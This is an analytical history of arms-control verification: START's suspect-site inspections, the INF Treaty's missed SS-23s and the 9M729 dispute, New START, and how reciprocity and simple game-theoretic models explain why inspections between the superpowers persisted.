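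The Lance was a small American battlefield missile, much slimmer than any missile START limited. Many warehouses, hangars and workshops in both countries could have held one. Some of them would have belonged to companies doing secret work for the American government, and the office was probably thinking of its own satellite contractors.

START, which Gorbachev and Bush signed in July 1991, allowed each side to conduct suspect-site inspections at three facilities. Inspectors could visit a plant under this provision only if it was on the list, regardless of its size or any suspicions about it.

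Two other parts of START suggest why the Americans accepted this. The treaty's data listed submarines at their home bases even while they were being overhauled in naval shipyards. According to the American government's analysis of the data exchange, the negotiators did this to keep shipyards out of the treaty, because the navies could not have protected sensitive technology there during an inspection. The rules for visits to unlisted places had a similar purpose. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, the government describes its aim as balancing verification against special protection for sensitive facilities. The same concerns had led Washington in 1987 to drop its demand for inspections anywhere.

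### The facilities on the list

The three American facilities were:

- the Aerojet plant in Sacramento, California
- Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, Utah
- Hill Air Force Base at Ogden, Utah

These names come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) Inspectable Sites in the United States*. The federation's companion list, *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) Inspectable Sites in the Former Soviet Union*, names Zlatoust and Bershet' in Russia and Petropavlovsk in Kazakhstan as the three Soviet facilities. Both lists date from December 1997.

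The lists do not describe the work done at each site, but other documents describe some of it. Aerojet was a rocket company. The Magna plant, which had made Pershing II motors, already had foreign monitors at its gate under the INF Treaty, but they could not go inside. START gave Russian inspectors the right to search the interior, so Russia could check the plant in both ways between 1995 and 2001.

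In a May 1996 statement, printed with the U.S. State Department's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995), the American delegation named Hill, a repair base, as a place where inspectors could measure the first stages of Minuteman missiles. Russian teams could therefore also visit Hill's missile repair facility for an ordinary data update inspection.

Bershet' had a silo missile base and a base for rail-mobile missiles, both of which START covered separately. A plant there that could assemble mobile missiles would have been especially useful to a cheater, since a new missile would not have had far to travel.

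### Why "suspect" did not mean suspected

Listing a facility was not an accusation. In its analysis, the American government describes the listed facilities as "believed to be capable" of secretly assembling mobile missiles or their first stages, but does not claim that anyone believed they were doing so.

The rules for adding facilities were just as impersonal. The inspection protocol, in the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, required a party to list a plant in two cases:

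- **New production:** the plant began to make missiles at least as large as one of that party's mobile missiles, and had no foreign monitors at its gate. The parties could agree on exceptions.
- **Past monitoring:** foreign monitors had been at the plant's gate under START and had left.

Under the second rule, a plant that had once assembled mobile missiles remained subject to some inspection after the monitors left. It would still have had much of the equipment and many of the workers needed to assemble them again.

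Russia had the right to monitor the Thiokol plant at Promontory, which finished the Peacekeeper's first stage, but never did, so there was no monitoring to end. In December 1997 the plant therefore had no Russian monitors at its gate and was not on the suspect-site list either. Russia could have sent monitors at any time.

The parties could also agree to remove a facility from the list. They already had this power, but the United States asked for a paragraph saying so, to make clear that listings were not meant to be permanent. The United States expected a facility to be removed if it no longer met the criteria.

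Because both governments knew which facilities were on the list, a government planning to cheat would have avoided them. The inspections could still make cheating harder by denying it some of its best-equipped plants. It would have had to set up an assembly hall somewhere less suitable, bring in heavy equipment and skilled workers, and hope to escape detection by satellites and informants. The inspections added less if many suitable plants were missing from the list, and a country with a large missile industry presumably had more than three suitable plants.

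### What an inspection involved

The right to conduct suspect-site inspections began on 19 May 1995, 165 days after START entered into force. The negotiators had intended it to begin as soon as the baseline inspections ended. The parties later moved the end of the baseline period to day 205 but did not change the suspect-site date, so both kinds of inspection were possible for about six weeks.

A party could carry out only one suspect-site inspection at a time, and each counted toward its yearly limit of 15 data update inspections.

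Suspect-site inspections shared a quota with visits to declared sites, so inspecting a plant where the host declared nothing meant one less visit to a base where it declared dozens of missiles. For a time after 1995 there were four listed facilities on the former Soviet side. With the usual cap of two visits to each, the United States could have made eight suspect-site inspections a year. That would have left seven visits for about 65 declared sites, enough to reach 11 per cent of them instead of 23 per cent.

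The timetable and the size of the team were the usual ones for a short-notice inspection. But no mobile missile, first stage or first-stage motor was supposed to be at the site, so the inspectors did not have to compare a count with a total. A single motor would have been enough to show a violation, as a single missile was under the INF Treaty.

The ban on moving things off the site reflected this. It applies to vehicles, containers and canisters big enough to hide one of these items, and to covered objects big enough to be one. It does not mention a missile in plain view. A host that drove one out uncovered would have risked a satellite photographing the violation.

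Each side had to give the other a scale diagram of every suspect-site facility within 30 days of signing the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex J. Other Requirements*. The host country drew each site's boundary. Inspectors could search everything inside the boundary unless the parties had agreed otherwise, but they could not search a building outside it, such as a workshop across the road.

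The host had less freedom inside the boundary, at least as the United States read the treaty. In December 1995 the United States stated that a host could leave certain large buildings off a diagram if it did not intend to use them for missiles, but that inspectors would still have the right to enter those buildings.

The host could not shrink the site on its own. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Joint Statements* records that the joint commission approved a boundary change at Sacramento in June 1997. The statement cites a rule for changes that left some land outside the new boundary but none of the buildings the old diagram had to show, which required the commission to agree on both the new boundary and how inspectors would check the land before it became off limits. The details are in a classified attachment.

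### Searching for a motor that the treaty would not name

Under START's size criterion, inspectors could open more containers if they were looking for something smaller. They could therefore open more when looking for only the motor inside a first stage than when looking for the whole stage.

Suppose the imaginary 8-metre first stage has a motor 6.5 metres long, measured between the two domes that close its ends. Under the 97 per cent rule, inspectors looking for the whole stage could open only crates at least 7.76 metres long, so the host could have kept a bare motor in a 7-metre crate and refused to open it. If the inspectors were looking for the motor, the threshold would drop to about 6.3 metres, and the host would have had to show them the inside of the crate.

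START based its size threshold on the length of the motor, expressed as an unexplained "agreed percentage" of the first stage's length. In the hypothetical case, this would be about 81 percent.

The Soviet delegation never confirmed the real figure. But anyone with the treaty's annex and the data exchange could have calculated it by dividing the motor's length in the annex by the stage's length in the data exchange. Omitting the percentage therefore hid nothing from the Americans, but it let Soviet officials sign a treaty that did not appear to regulate something they had refused to limit.

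If either side later built a smaller mobile missile, its motor would set a new threshold. A U.S. Department of Defense list of the joint commission's agreements includes a change to the size criteria for the second variant of the RS-12M, a newer Russian missile.

### Unlisted places and the special access visit

If American analysts saw something suspicious at a plant that was not on the list, the United States had no right to send inspectors there. It could take the matter to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission and propose a special access visit, which required the other side's agreement.

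Either side could call a special session of the commission about an "urgent concern". The American analysis says that this procedure had no precedent in recent arms control agreements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, the treaty text itself, lays out the steps:

1. The side with the concern said what kind of weapon it involved and proposed a date and place for the session. It could also propose a way to settle the matter, such as a visit to the place in question.
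2. The other side had seven days to answer. It could accept the visit, suggest some other solution, or offer neither.
3. It could also propose a later date for the session, but no more than ten days later.
4. If the two sides agreed on a visit or another solution, they could skip the session. Otherwise they met for up to 30 days.

If the United States had asked for a session to begin a week after its request, Russia could have delayed it until day 17, and the talks in Geneva could have run until day 47 without any inspection. By contrast, inspectors would have reached a listed facility nine hours after naming it.

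Even a host that agreed to a special access visit could have emptied the building beforehand. It could also have kept certain rooms closed, because the parties had to agree on the rules for each visit separately. The American analysis describes these visits as roughly equivalent to suspect-site inspections with a right of refusal.

The deadlines did have some value, because the commission's ordinary sessions had no time limit and one side could have let an awkward question drag on for months. In a special session, it had to respond within a week, and the talks could last no longer than a month. A flat refusal would also have been some evidence of a violation, since a government with an empty warehouse has less reason to keep inspectors out. But the government might have had other reasons, such as a secret satellite programme. The United States had insisted on protecting such sites on its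 own territory, so it could not easily have treated a Russian refusal as proof of guilt.

The parties agreed to keep the commission's work confidential, so a government could have asked for such a visit without the public knowing. Some issues that the commission made public show how the parties dealt with less urgent doubts. In 1995 the United States had questions about the rail-mobile missile base at Bershet', where the site diagram left out some rail spurs beyond the gate. A missile train could have parked on those spurs, outside the area that inspectors could search. That December the United States dropped its questions on the understanding that Russia would not keep or maintain missiles or launchers there.

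A few months later the American delegation accepted Russian assurances about a plant at Perm' that Russia proposed to use for destroying missiles. It warned that even a limited number of mobile missiles there, outside the treaty's rules on location, would contradict those assurances. In both cases the Americans settled for a promise, which they could check at least partly by satellite.

### How much the two sides used the right

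The quota of two visits a year to each facility limited Russia to six suspect-site inspections a year at the three American facilities, or 90 over the treaty's fifteen years. The United States could make up to eight a year while four former Soviet facilities were on the list. The shared quota gave both governments a reason to make few of these visits, but the Federation of American Scientists' lists do not include how many either side made.

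American teams probably did not find a hidden mobile missile at any of these plants. When the State Department published its complaints about Russia in 2010, the chief American negotiator of New START said that none of them alleged cheating. A mobile missile or a first-stage motor at Zlatoust would have been hard to describe as anything else. However, finding nothing at the listed plants is weak evidence that nobody was assembling missiles in secret, since a careful cheater would have been least likely to do it there.

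The list of former Soviet facilities changed at least twice. American monitors arrived at Pavlograd in early 1995, but the United States and Ukraine soon agreed to make the plant a suspect site, and the monitors left that May. A maximum of two visits a year replaced round-the-clock monitoring of the gate by up to 30 people.

This was a large drop in coverage. If a plant had secretly assembled missiles for one month each year, monitors at the gate would have had a chance to catch every missile that left. With two visits on random dates, the chance of at least one falling in that month would have been only about 16 per cent. If the plant had assembled missiles for half the year, the chance would have risen to 75 per cent.

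The risk at Pavlograd was small enough to make this acceptable. Ukraine had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons and was giving up the missiles it had inherited, so it had little reason to build new ones in secret. The agreement also spared both countries the trouble of keeping a permanent foreign team at the plant.

The other change was the removal of the facility at Bershet' from the list, which the parties agreed to in the commission's fifty-first numbered agreement. The facility was still on the December 1997 list, so the removal probably came later. The Defense Department gives only the agreement's title, but under the American reading of the rules, the natural reason would be that the plant could no longer assemble mobile missiles.

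That left Zlatoust, Petropavlovsk and Pavlograd, unless the parties made other changes. Only Zlatoust was in Russia, the one former Soviet state that was keeping its nuclear weapons, so the United States was left with the right to search for secret assembly at only one site there. The other two were in countries that had given up their nuclear weapons.

### New START drops the category

New START, signed in April 2010, had no suspect-site inspections. It allowed 18 inspections a year, compared with START's 28, and all of them were at declared facilities. It did not bring back the American monitors at Votkinsk either.

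New START's supporters argued that the danger behind the old rules had turned out to be much smaller than it seemed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group that backed the treaty, cites Linton Brooks, the chief American negotiator at the end of the START talks, who said that the fear of large numbers of spare Soviet missiles had not proved genuine. New START also dropped the cap on missiles in storage, so a hidden stock would have given Russia less of an advantage over what it could lawfully own.

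The Center also noted that the new treaty gave every long-range missile and heavy bomber its own identifying number, whereas START had required one only for mobile missiles. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the factory. Over time, American analysts could follow each missile from the factory to a base and through its repairs.

The Heritage Foundation, whose analysts had also attacked the INF inspection rules in 1987, subtitled its paper on the new treaty "Potemkin Village Verification". The paper listed suspect-site inspections among START's tools and argued that only two of START's verification provisions had survived relatively intact.

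The critics had a point about the identifying numbers. Russia's declared missiles would each have a number and a notice, but a missile assembled in secret would have neither. Inspectors could notice the missing number only if someone brought the missile to a base where they checked numbers. The supporters' better argument was that few people still expected Russia to build such a missile.

The old suspect-site list would have been little help in finding covert missile assembly. In its last years it probably covered a single plant in Russia, which American inspectors could search for two days a year. Losing the monitors at Votkinsk, Russia's main assembly plant, mattered more because they had seen every new mobile missile that left it.

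## Missiles the inspections did not find: the SS-23 and the 9M729

INF inspectors are known to have missed two groups of missiles. Three Soviet allies held 72 SS-23s that never appeared in the treaty's data exchange, and American officials learned of them only in 1990. Russia later developed the 9M729, a cruise missile that the United States says violated the treaty.

Inspectors who may visit only declared sites can miss a missile if its owner keeps it at an undeclared site at home, puts it in a country where they have no inspection rights, or builds it after inspections have ended. Critics in 1987 worried mostly about the first possibility, a missile hidden in a Soviet barn or tunnel. No such missile has come to light, though some may have gone undetected. The SS-23s were in other countries, and Russia fielded the 9M729 long after the last INF inspection.

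### The SS-23s in Eastern Europe

The SS-23 was a mobile ballistic missile that nearly stayed out of the treaty. The Soviet side put its range at 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit of 500. In April 1987 Shultz pressed Gorbachev to include it. Gorbachev gave way, and according to the National Security Archive, his military criticised him heavily for it. In October 1989 the Soviet Union announced that it had finished destroying its SS-23s, 239 in all.

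The Soviet Union had given away other SS-23s about two years before it signed the INF Treaty. East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria received 24 each, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997).

Accounts of the discovery differ. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) reprints the official American version, in which the United States first learned of the missiles in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was destroying some. *Soviet-Made Rockets May Violate Pact* (1990), a Newsday report of 7 March 1990 carried in the Roanoke Times, credits the discovery to an American military mission that was driving through East Germany and photographed what looked like a battalion of SS-23s with East German markings. The mission may have gone to look after hearing the news. Treaty inspectors played no part in either version.

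Moscow confirmed the transfers when Washington asked, but the number of missiles took longer to establish. The Czechoslovak government first said that it alone had received 72, according to an Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times (1990). Statements by local officials suggested that the three countries together had as many as 100, and later that they had fewer than 50. Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, complained that the United States had to rely on what other governments said. Hyde (1990) said in *The SS-23 Issue* that American intelligence had not known enough even to be suspicious.

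### Why the missiles were not on the list

The INF Treaty required each party to eliminate "its" missiles. Moscow argued that these SS-23s had belonged to other countries since before the signing, and that none of those countries was a party to the treaty. On this reading, the Soviet Union had no duty to list them.

The date of the transfers was therefore crucial. The American government argued that the treaty in effect banned transfers after the signing, because each side had to destroy all its missiles and could not make new ones for any purpose. An East German official account gave the date as 1985, two years too early for that ban to apply. Hyde doubted that American intelligence could ever confirm the date, since it had not noticed the transfers when they happened.

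American negotiators did not ask in 1987 whether any Soviet ally had such missiles, partly because the United States had a similar arrangement with West Germany. West Germany owned 72 Pershing IA missiles, with a range of about 780 kilometres, and the United States kept the nuclear warheads for them. The United States refused to negotiate over an ally's weapons. According to a Senate report that Hafemeister quotes, it did not want to discuss the Pershings, and questions about Soviet allies would have invited questions about West Germany.

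The Soviet Union was meanwhile demanding that West Germany scrap the Pershings, which Shevardnadze called the main obstacle to a treaty. On 1 July 1987 Erich Honecker, the East German leader, told the visiting mayor of Bremen that it would be bad if West Germany played "a negative role", according to Wentker's *The German Democratic Republic, Gorbachev, and the INF Treaty*. In August Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, promised to destroy the Pershings once the superpowers had eliminated their missiles. By then East Germany had probably had SS-23s of its own for about two years, but neither Moscow nor East Berlin mentioned them.

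Richter writes that the Soviet Union wanted the INF Treaty to be multilateral so that it would bind West Germany too, but that the United States insisted on a bilateral treaty. A treaty that bound both sides' allies would probably have covered the SS-23s, unless Moscow had negotiated an exception for them.

### What Washington concluded

George Bush sent Congress a first report on the affair in February 1991, and his administration followed it with a longer one in September. The September report found that the Soviet Union had in effect run an undisclosed "program of cooperation" (the term for an arrangement like the one for the German Pershings) with its allies. It also reaffirmed an earlier finding that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith.

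When such a programme ended, the treaty required the superpower to destroy the missiles' re-entry vehicles under the agreed procedures. The administration concluded that the Soviet Union had probably violated this requirement for the SS-23s, but it did not call the transfers themselves a violation.

The finding of bad faith seems fair. The Soviet negotiators spent months attacking West Germany's openly acknowledged missiles while staying silent about very similar ones in their own alliance. Hyde, a harsh critic, said it was still unclear whether the negotiators had ever flatly denied the transfers, but that they should have mentioned them in numerous discussions. He also raised the possibility that the Soviet military had not told Gorbachev. He thought this would be worse, because the man signing the treaties would not control all the relevant military policies.

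The deception mattered more than the missiles themselves. Soviet officials said that the missiles carried only conventional warheads, although Hyde noted that others had since questioned this. By 1997 the United States had secured the destruction of the connecting sections that would have let the missiles carry nuclear warheads. Germany and the Czech Republic had destroyed all their SS-23s by then. Slovakia, which had inherited some of the Czechoslovak missiles, and Bulgaria each kept fewer than ten, citing cost, the environment and national security as reasons not to destroy them. Richter writes that the allies' missiles were destroyed between 1991 and 2002, outside the INF verification system.

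### Whether inspectors could have found the SS-23s

American inspectors could visit seven Soviet missile bases in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, because the Soviet Union had declared them and both host governments had consented. This right did not extend to East German army bases. Bulgaria had no declared Soviet sites, so inspectors had no reason to go there.

The "anywhere, anytime" proposal of March 1987 would not have closed this gap, because it excluded sites belonging to allied governments. The Soviet counter-proposal would have allowed access to any site in the parts of Western Europe where American missiles stood. If the Americans had demanded the same right in the East, inspectors could have entered East German and Czechoslovak army bases, but still not sites in Bulgaria.

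Even a right to enter every army base in all three countries would have been of little use without intelligence pointing to undeclared missiles. In 1988 the Pentagon publicly estimated that the Soviet Union had more than 75 SS-23s. The Soviets declared 200 at the signing and raised the figure to 239 when the treaty took effect. If American analysts could account for only about a third of the declared missiles, they could not have known that the list omitted another 72. Those 72 were at least 23 per cent of all the SS-23s then in existence (72 of 311).

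The treaty might have exposed the difference if it had required each side to state how many missiles of each type it had ever built and what had happened to each one. The Soviets would then have had to disclose the transfers or falsify the records. A direct question during the negotiations would have had much the same effect. Lying would have been risky, because three other governments knew the truth and one of them collapsed within two years. Lying would also have given the United States a much simpler complaint than the one about re-entry vehicles.

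### The 9M729 and its two sets of tests

The INF Treaty's ban stayed in force after its inspection rights ended in May 2001. From then on, the United States could not demand to inspect any Russian site under the treaty, declared or not, and this became a serious weakness.

The fullest public account of the 9M729 is a statement from late 2018, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. Coats said that Russia had probably begun to develop the missile in secret by the mid-2000s. Novator, the bureau that designed it, was also developing similar missiles that the treaty permitted.

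According to Coats, Russia disguised the missile by exploiting an exception in the treaty. Either country could test a cruise missile of any range from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia first fired the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which could look like a test of a naval missile. It then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, which could look like a test of a permitted short-range weapon. By combining the two kinds of test, Russia developed a missile that could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher.

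To prove a violation, the United States therefore had to show that the missile was the same in both sets of tests. Nitze had argued in 1987 that the Soviets could not test a banned missile without being detected. He was partly right. According to Ford's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020), the United States did detect the 9M729, but the tests began in 2008 and American officials first raised the matter with Russia in May 2013. The State Department said in each of its compliance reports for 2010 to 2013 that no new INF issues had come up. Coats did not say when American analysts first connected the two sets of tests.

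The Obama administration made the accusation public in 2014 but did not name the missile or publish its evidence. Officials told Kevin Ryan, a retired American general, that they were protecting their sources and methods. *After the INF Treaty* (Ryan, 2017) quotes a State Department report listing the further details Washington had given Moscow, including the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies involved and Russia's own designation for the launcher's chassis.

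Russia went on to deploy the missile. A New York Times report of February 2017, which Ryan cites, put the force at two battalions, each with four launchers. One battalion was still at the Kapustin Yar test site, and the other had moved to an operational base two months earlier. Coats spoke of "multiple battalions" by the end of 2018.

### Russia's denials and the January 2019 display

Russia denied any violation throughout, but its account of the missile changed. According to Coats, Russia did not admit that the new missile existed until the United States published its name, 9M729, in late 2017. It then said the missile could not fly as far as the treaty's lower limit. Coats also accused the Russians of asking for more information mainly to find out how the United States had detected the missile.

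In December 2018 Vladimir Shamanov, chair of the defence committee in the lower house of Russia's parliament, said the only American evidence was an alleged test of an Iskander-M system beyond 500 kilometres. He denied the test had happened, according to The Moscow Times (2018). His reported remarks did not address the launches from a fixed launcher, which were the basis of the American case.

Russia made accusations in return, the most serious about an American missile-defence base in Romania. The base's launcher was a land version of one that fired both interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships, and Russia said that it could fire Tomahawks too. The United States replied that the launcher would need different software, among other things, to do so. Russia also complained about American drones and the rocket boosters used in tests. Ryan thought that Russia had definitely broken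 the treaty if the press reports were accurate, but that the United States had come so close to breaking it with its launchers that the difference was negligible. That treats the two cases as too similar, because by his own account Russia had tested and deployed its missile, while the American capability was untested and unintended.

In January 2019 Russia showed the 9M729 at a briefing in Moscow. Officials gave its range as 480 kilometres, ten less than that of the older 9M728. *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019), a post on the specialist Pavel Podvig's website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, gives more weight to a statement by General Matveyevskiy, the head of the Russian rocket and artillery forces. He said that every surface-to-surface missile tested at the site between 2008 and 2014, apart from intercontinental missiles, had flown less than the treaty's limit.

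This directly contradicted the American account, unless Russia was leaving out missiles it classed as naval. Podvig argued that the United States now had to say exactly where Russia was wrong. But looking at a missile in a hall could not show what had happened in a flight years earlier. The range of a cruise missile depends mainly on its engine and how much fuel it carries, and Russia could have displayed the missile without revealing either.

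The American account is more likely. NATO and the Netherlands also accused Russia of a violation, and it is hard to see why Russia would have denied for years that a lawful missile existed. But the United States never published the flight data, so people outside government had to rely on its word and its allies' word.

### What an inspection could have settled

The United States had much better leads on the 9M729 than on the SS-23s. It knew the test site, the companies and the type of launcher. With the right to inspect undeclared sites in 2014, it could have sent a team to Kapustin Yar while Russia was still denying that the missile existed. Finding a launcher there would have ended that denial three years earlier.

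Extending the old INF inspections would have helped less, because Russia had no reason to add a 9M729 base to the list of declared sites while it maintained that the missile was legal. Even a visit modeled on START's special access visits would have required Russian consent.

Inspectors who reached the missile would then have had to establish its range. The two governments had agreed beforehand on how to tell an SS-20 from an SS-25, but they had no such test for the 9M729. Inspectors would probably have needed to see inside the missile, work out how much fuel it held, and examine several others in case the host had prepared one for them. The launcher in Romania posed a similar problem, because Russian inspectors would have seen immediately that it was there but could not have judged its software by looking at the launcher.

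The end of inspections also left the treaty's Special Verification Commission with little to do. It met in October 2003 and did not meet again until 2016, when the United States called a session and presented its evidence. In 1990 experts from both sides had settled the Votkinsk X-ray dispute within days, but by 2013 the two governments had no active INF inspectors and no recent habit of solving such problems together. That may have made the 9M729 dispute harder to resolve, although more frequent meetings of experts would not have persuaded a government that had decided to deploy a banned missile to give it up.

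### The end of the treaty

The United States announced in October 2018 that it intended to leave the treaty. On 4 December it gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. Andrea Thompson, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said Russia could scrap the missile, scrap the launcher, or verifiably change the system so it could not exceed the permitted range, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Must Scrap or Alter Missiles to Comply With INF Treaty* (2018). Russia did none of these. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019 and withdrew on 2 August, after the six months' notice ended.

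By then neither government was strongly attached to the ban. Ford, a senior State Department official when he wrote his paper, writes that Russia openly wanted to end or change the treaty by 2004 at the latest. In October 2017 Vladimir Putin described it as one-sided disarmament, because the United States had kept missiles at sea and in the air that the Soviet Union lacked. The US Congress had authorised $58 million for research on a new ground-launched missile with a range of up to 5,500 kilometres. An inspection might have shown who was right about the 9M729, but it would not have given either country a reason to stay in the treaty.

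## Whether reciprocity made the inspections work

The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, inspected each other's declared sites for thirteen years under the INF Treaty and almost fifteen under START, although they distrusted each other and had no arbiter to settle their disputes. Reciprocity is one explanation for why the inspections continued. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called it "a key tenet of strategic arms control", according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a digest published for the American Society of International Law. But by then Russia had been turning away American inspectors for ten months, even though New START gave both countries the same rights.

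### How equal rights could restrain both sides

Reciprocity gives a government a reason to demand less, because it must grant the other side every right it demands for itself. NATO's 1979 guidelines, which predate the INF talks and are listed in Staples's overview, required any agreement to respect "the principle of equality, both in limits and rights". In August 1987 this principle counted against the American demand to inspect anywhere, because American agencies did not want Soviet officers at their sites.

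Reciprocity also shaped small rules. START limited how many inspectors each side could list and how often it could change the names. According to the American analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists, the FBI had to check the background of every Soviet inspector and monitor, and these limits kept the job manageable. The treaty set no limit on aircrew, because the American command that flew the inspectors changed its crews often. In return, the United States had to accept an unlimited list of Soviet aircrew.

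Once inspections began, a country that refused to open a shed to inspectors could expect the same treatment when it next inspected the other side. This threat could deter refusals only if the country valued its own inspections.

The On-Site Inspection Agency had another reason for restraint, because its own escorts would have to accept any interpretation of the rules that its inspectors secured. It is harder to say how often this made an inspector hold back.

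Hosts also paid most of the costs of a visit within their own country. A host that tried to save money by treating visitors badly could expect its own officers to get the same treatment.

The two governments still quarrelled under the INF Treaty over charges for parking inspection aircraft, and START's text settled the matter. Reciprocity alone may not have been enough to settle it, because identical charges would have favoured the country that received more visits. By Ambassador Steiner's count, the United States made 540 inspections and the other side made 311. If every visit had involved one aircraft and a parking charge of $1,000, the United States would have paid $540,000 and received $311,000.

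The burden of hosting inspections probably mattered more over time. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011), both countries found many of START's verification rules too intrusive and too expensive. In New START they agreed to fewer visits, but inspectors could do in one visit to a missile base what had taken two under START.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows what can happen when only one side has to admit inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) describes how the United States kept demanding more access and Iraq kept resisting. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but inspectors who searched them could also learn how he was guarded, at a time when the CIA was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. No Iraqi inspectors would visit the United States, so its demands exposed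 none of its own secrets. The comparison is rough because Iraq had just lost a war. Still, the United States gave up its broadest demand when Soviet inspectors would have had the same right, but kept pressing Iraq for access it did not have to grant in return.

### A simple model of access and refusal

A simple repeated game shows when the fear of losing access is enough to keep inspections going. Suppose two governments have the same inspection rights. Each year, access to the other's sites is worth *v* to a government, and admitting the other's inspectors does it harm *k*, mostly by exposing secrets and disrupting work. A government that refuses to admit inspectors can still make its own visits that year, but neither side has any access from the next year on. Each government values next year's gains and losses at a fraction *δ* of the same gains and losses today.

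A government that always complies gains *v − k* every year, which is worth *(v − k)/(1 − δ)* in total. One that refuses gains *v* this year and nothing afterwards. Compliance pays if

*(v − k)/(1 − δ) ≥ v*, which simplifies to *δ ≥ k/v*.

With *v* = 10 and *k* = 6, a government that complies gains 4 a year, and one that refuses gains 10 once. Complying is at least as good as refusing if *δ* is 0.6 or more. If *δ* is 0.9, complying is worth 40 in total. If *δ* is 0.5, it is worth only 8, and the government does better to refuse.

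Less intrusive inspections make compliance easier to sustain. If *k* falls from 6 to 3, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.3. If *v* falls below *k*, the government loses something every year it complies, so no amount of patience can sustain compliance.

The fraction *δ* also depends on how likely the treaty is to survive. A government that values next year's payoff at 0.9 of today's, but gives the treaty only a 60 per cent chance of lasting until then, has an effective *δ* of 0.54 and should refuse.

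The values of *v* and *k* could differ between the two governments, which had equal quotas but unequal numbers of sites and different secrets. The arrangement lasts only if even the less satisfied government benefits from it.

Among other omissions, the model has no end date, whereas the INF Treaty's inspection rights had a known last day. With a known end date, a government in the model should refuse inspections in the final year because it has no future access to lose. If both governments expect that, they should also refuse the year before, and so on back to the first year. But inspections under the INF Treaty continued until 2001, and Russian inspectors counted warheads in Wyoming less than three months before START expired. The governments must have cared about something besides the next year's inspections, such as their reputations or the chance of another treaty.

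In the model, a refusal is also total and unmistakable, whereas most real disputes concerned a single machine or the cover on a single missile. If the first such dispute had ended all access, the INF inspections would have stopped at Votkinsk in March 1990. The model also omits satellites, the value of the weapons limits themselves, and the two governments' other disputes.

### What governments did when a host refused

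Both countries could retaliate in kind, but they seldom did. In the Votkinsk X-ray dispute of 1990, the United States protested and sent experts but did not expel the Soviet monitors from Magna.

A later dispute at Votkinsk ended less well for the United States. Schneider (2026), in *The INF Treaty and New START*, quotes State Department reports saying that on 25 December 1993 Russia shipped out what it called a training model of a new missile and refused to let the American monitors use all the INF procedures on it. The United States concluded that this and similar shipments violated several treaty provisions. An interim arrangement gave the monitors less than their full rights. The final settlement replaced their right to image the contents of a canister with a right to "selective imaging".

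Schneider, a severe critic of Russia's record and of American tolerance of it, calls the settlement an amendment of the treaty without the Senate's consent. His complaint is partly fair, since Russia had refused to honor a treaty right and the settlement then narrowed that right. But Washington could not have retaliated by denying the same right at Magna, because the Soviets had never installed an X-ray machine there. Washington would have had to restrict something else, and might have lost its own presence at Votkinsk.

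The table compares these disputes with the quarrel over warhead covers and the later refusal under New START.

| Dispute | What the host refused | What the other side could withhold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votkinsk, March 1990 | X-rays of departing missiles | Soviet monitoring at Magna | X-rays began within the month |
| Votkinsk, from December 1993 | Full INF procedures on a new missile | Russian monitoring at Magna, which had no X-ray machine | Narrower imaging rights |
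| Trident II, settled in 2005 | A view of the warheads without the hard cover | An equally clear view of Russian warheads | An extra measurement |
| New START, from August 2022 | All inspections | All inspections | No inspection since |

The other side responded by closing its own sites only under New START, and it waited ten months to do so. Under the earlier treaties, each government may have held back because both understood what they would lose if the other retaliated, in which case the threat of retaliation worked without being carried out. Or both may have wanted the inspections to continue for other reasons, so that no threat was needed.

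The dispute over warhead covers fits the first reading best. Any rule that made Russian covers more revealing would have applied to American ones too, so each country wanted a method that proved how many warheads a missile carried without exposing their design. At Votkinsk, American monitors wanted images of a missile still in production. Russia needed nothing comparable from the American plant at Magna, so equal rights gave the United States less leverage.

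### How much openness each side could afford

Coe and Vaynman offer a more general theory of why arms control succeeds or fails, based on what they call the transparency–security trade-off. In their model, one state might secretly build weapons and another wants to stop it. An agreement lasts only if monitoring is good enough to deter cheating but does not reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more by attacking or building up its own forces.

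Suppose a secret weapons effort has a 20 per cent chance of success in a given period, and success soon becomes obvious. If the other side has a 10 per cent chance of detecting an effort that has not yet succeeded, the cheater has a 28 per cent chance of losing the agreement's benefits (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1). If inspectors raise the chance of detection to 50 per cent, the chance of losing those benefits rises to 60 per cent. The same benefits can then deter a stronger temptation to cheat.

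Inspectors also see things they were not sent to find, such as weak defences or the layout of a base. An agreement therefore has a minimum level of openness, which depends on how tempting it is to cheat, and a maximum, which depends on the secrets at risk. No agreement is possible if the minimum is higher than the maximum. If inspections reveal nothing of military use, some level of openness will always support an agreement, however tempting it is to cheat.

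This theory does not require reciprocity. In the main version, only one side is inspected, and Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that similar results hold when both sides can arm and be monitored. A state will accept one-way inspection if it gets enough in return, such as relief from sanctions. Equal access is one possible benefit to offer, and it suited two superpowers that would not have accepted being treated as inferior.

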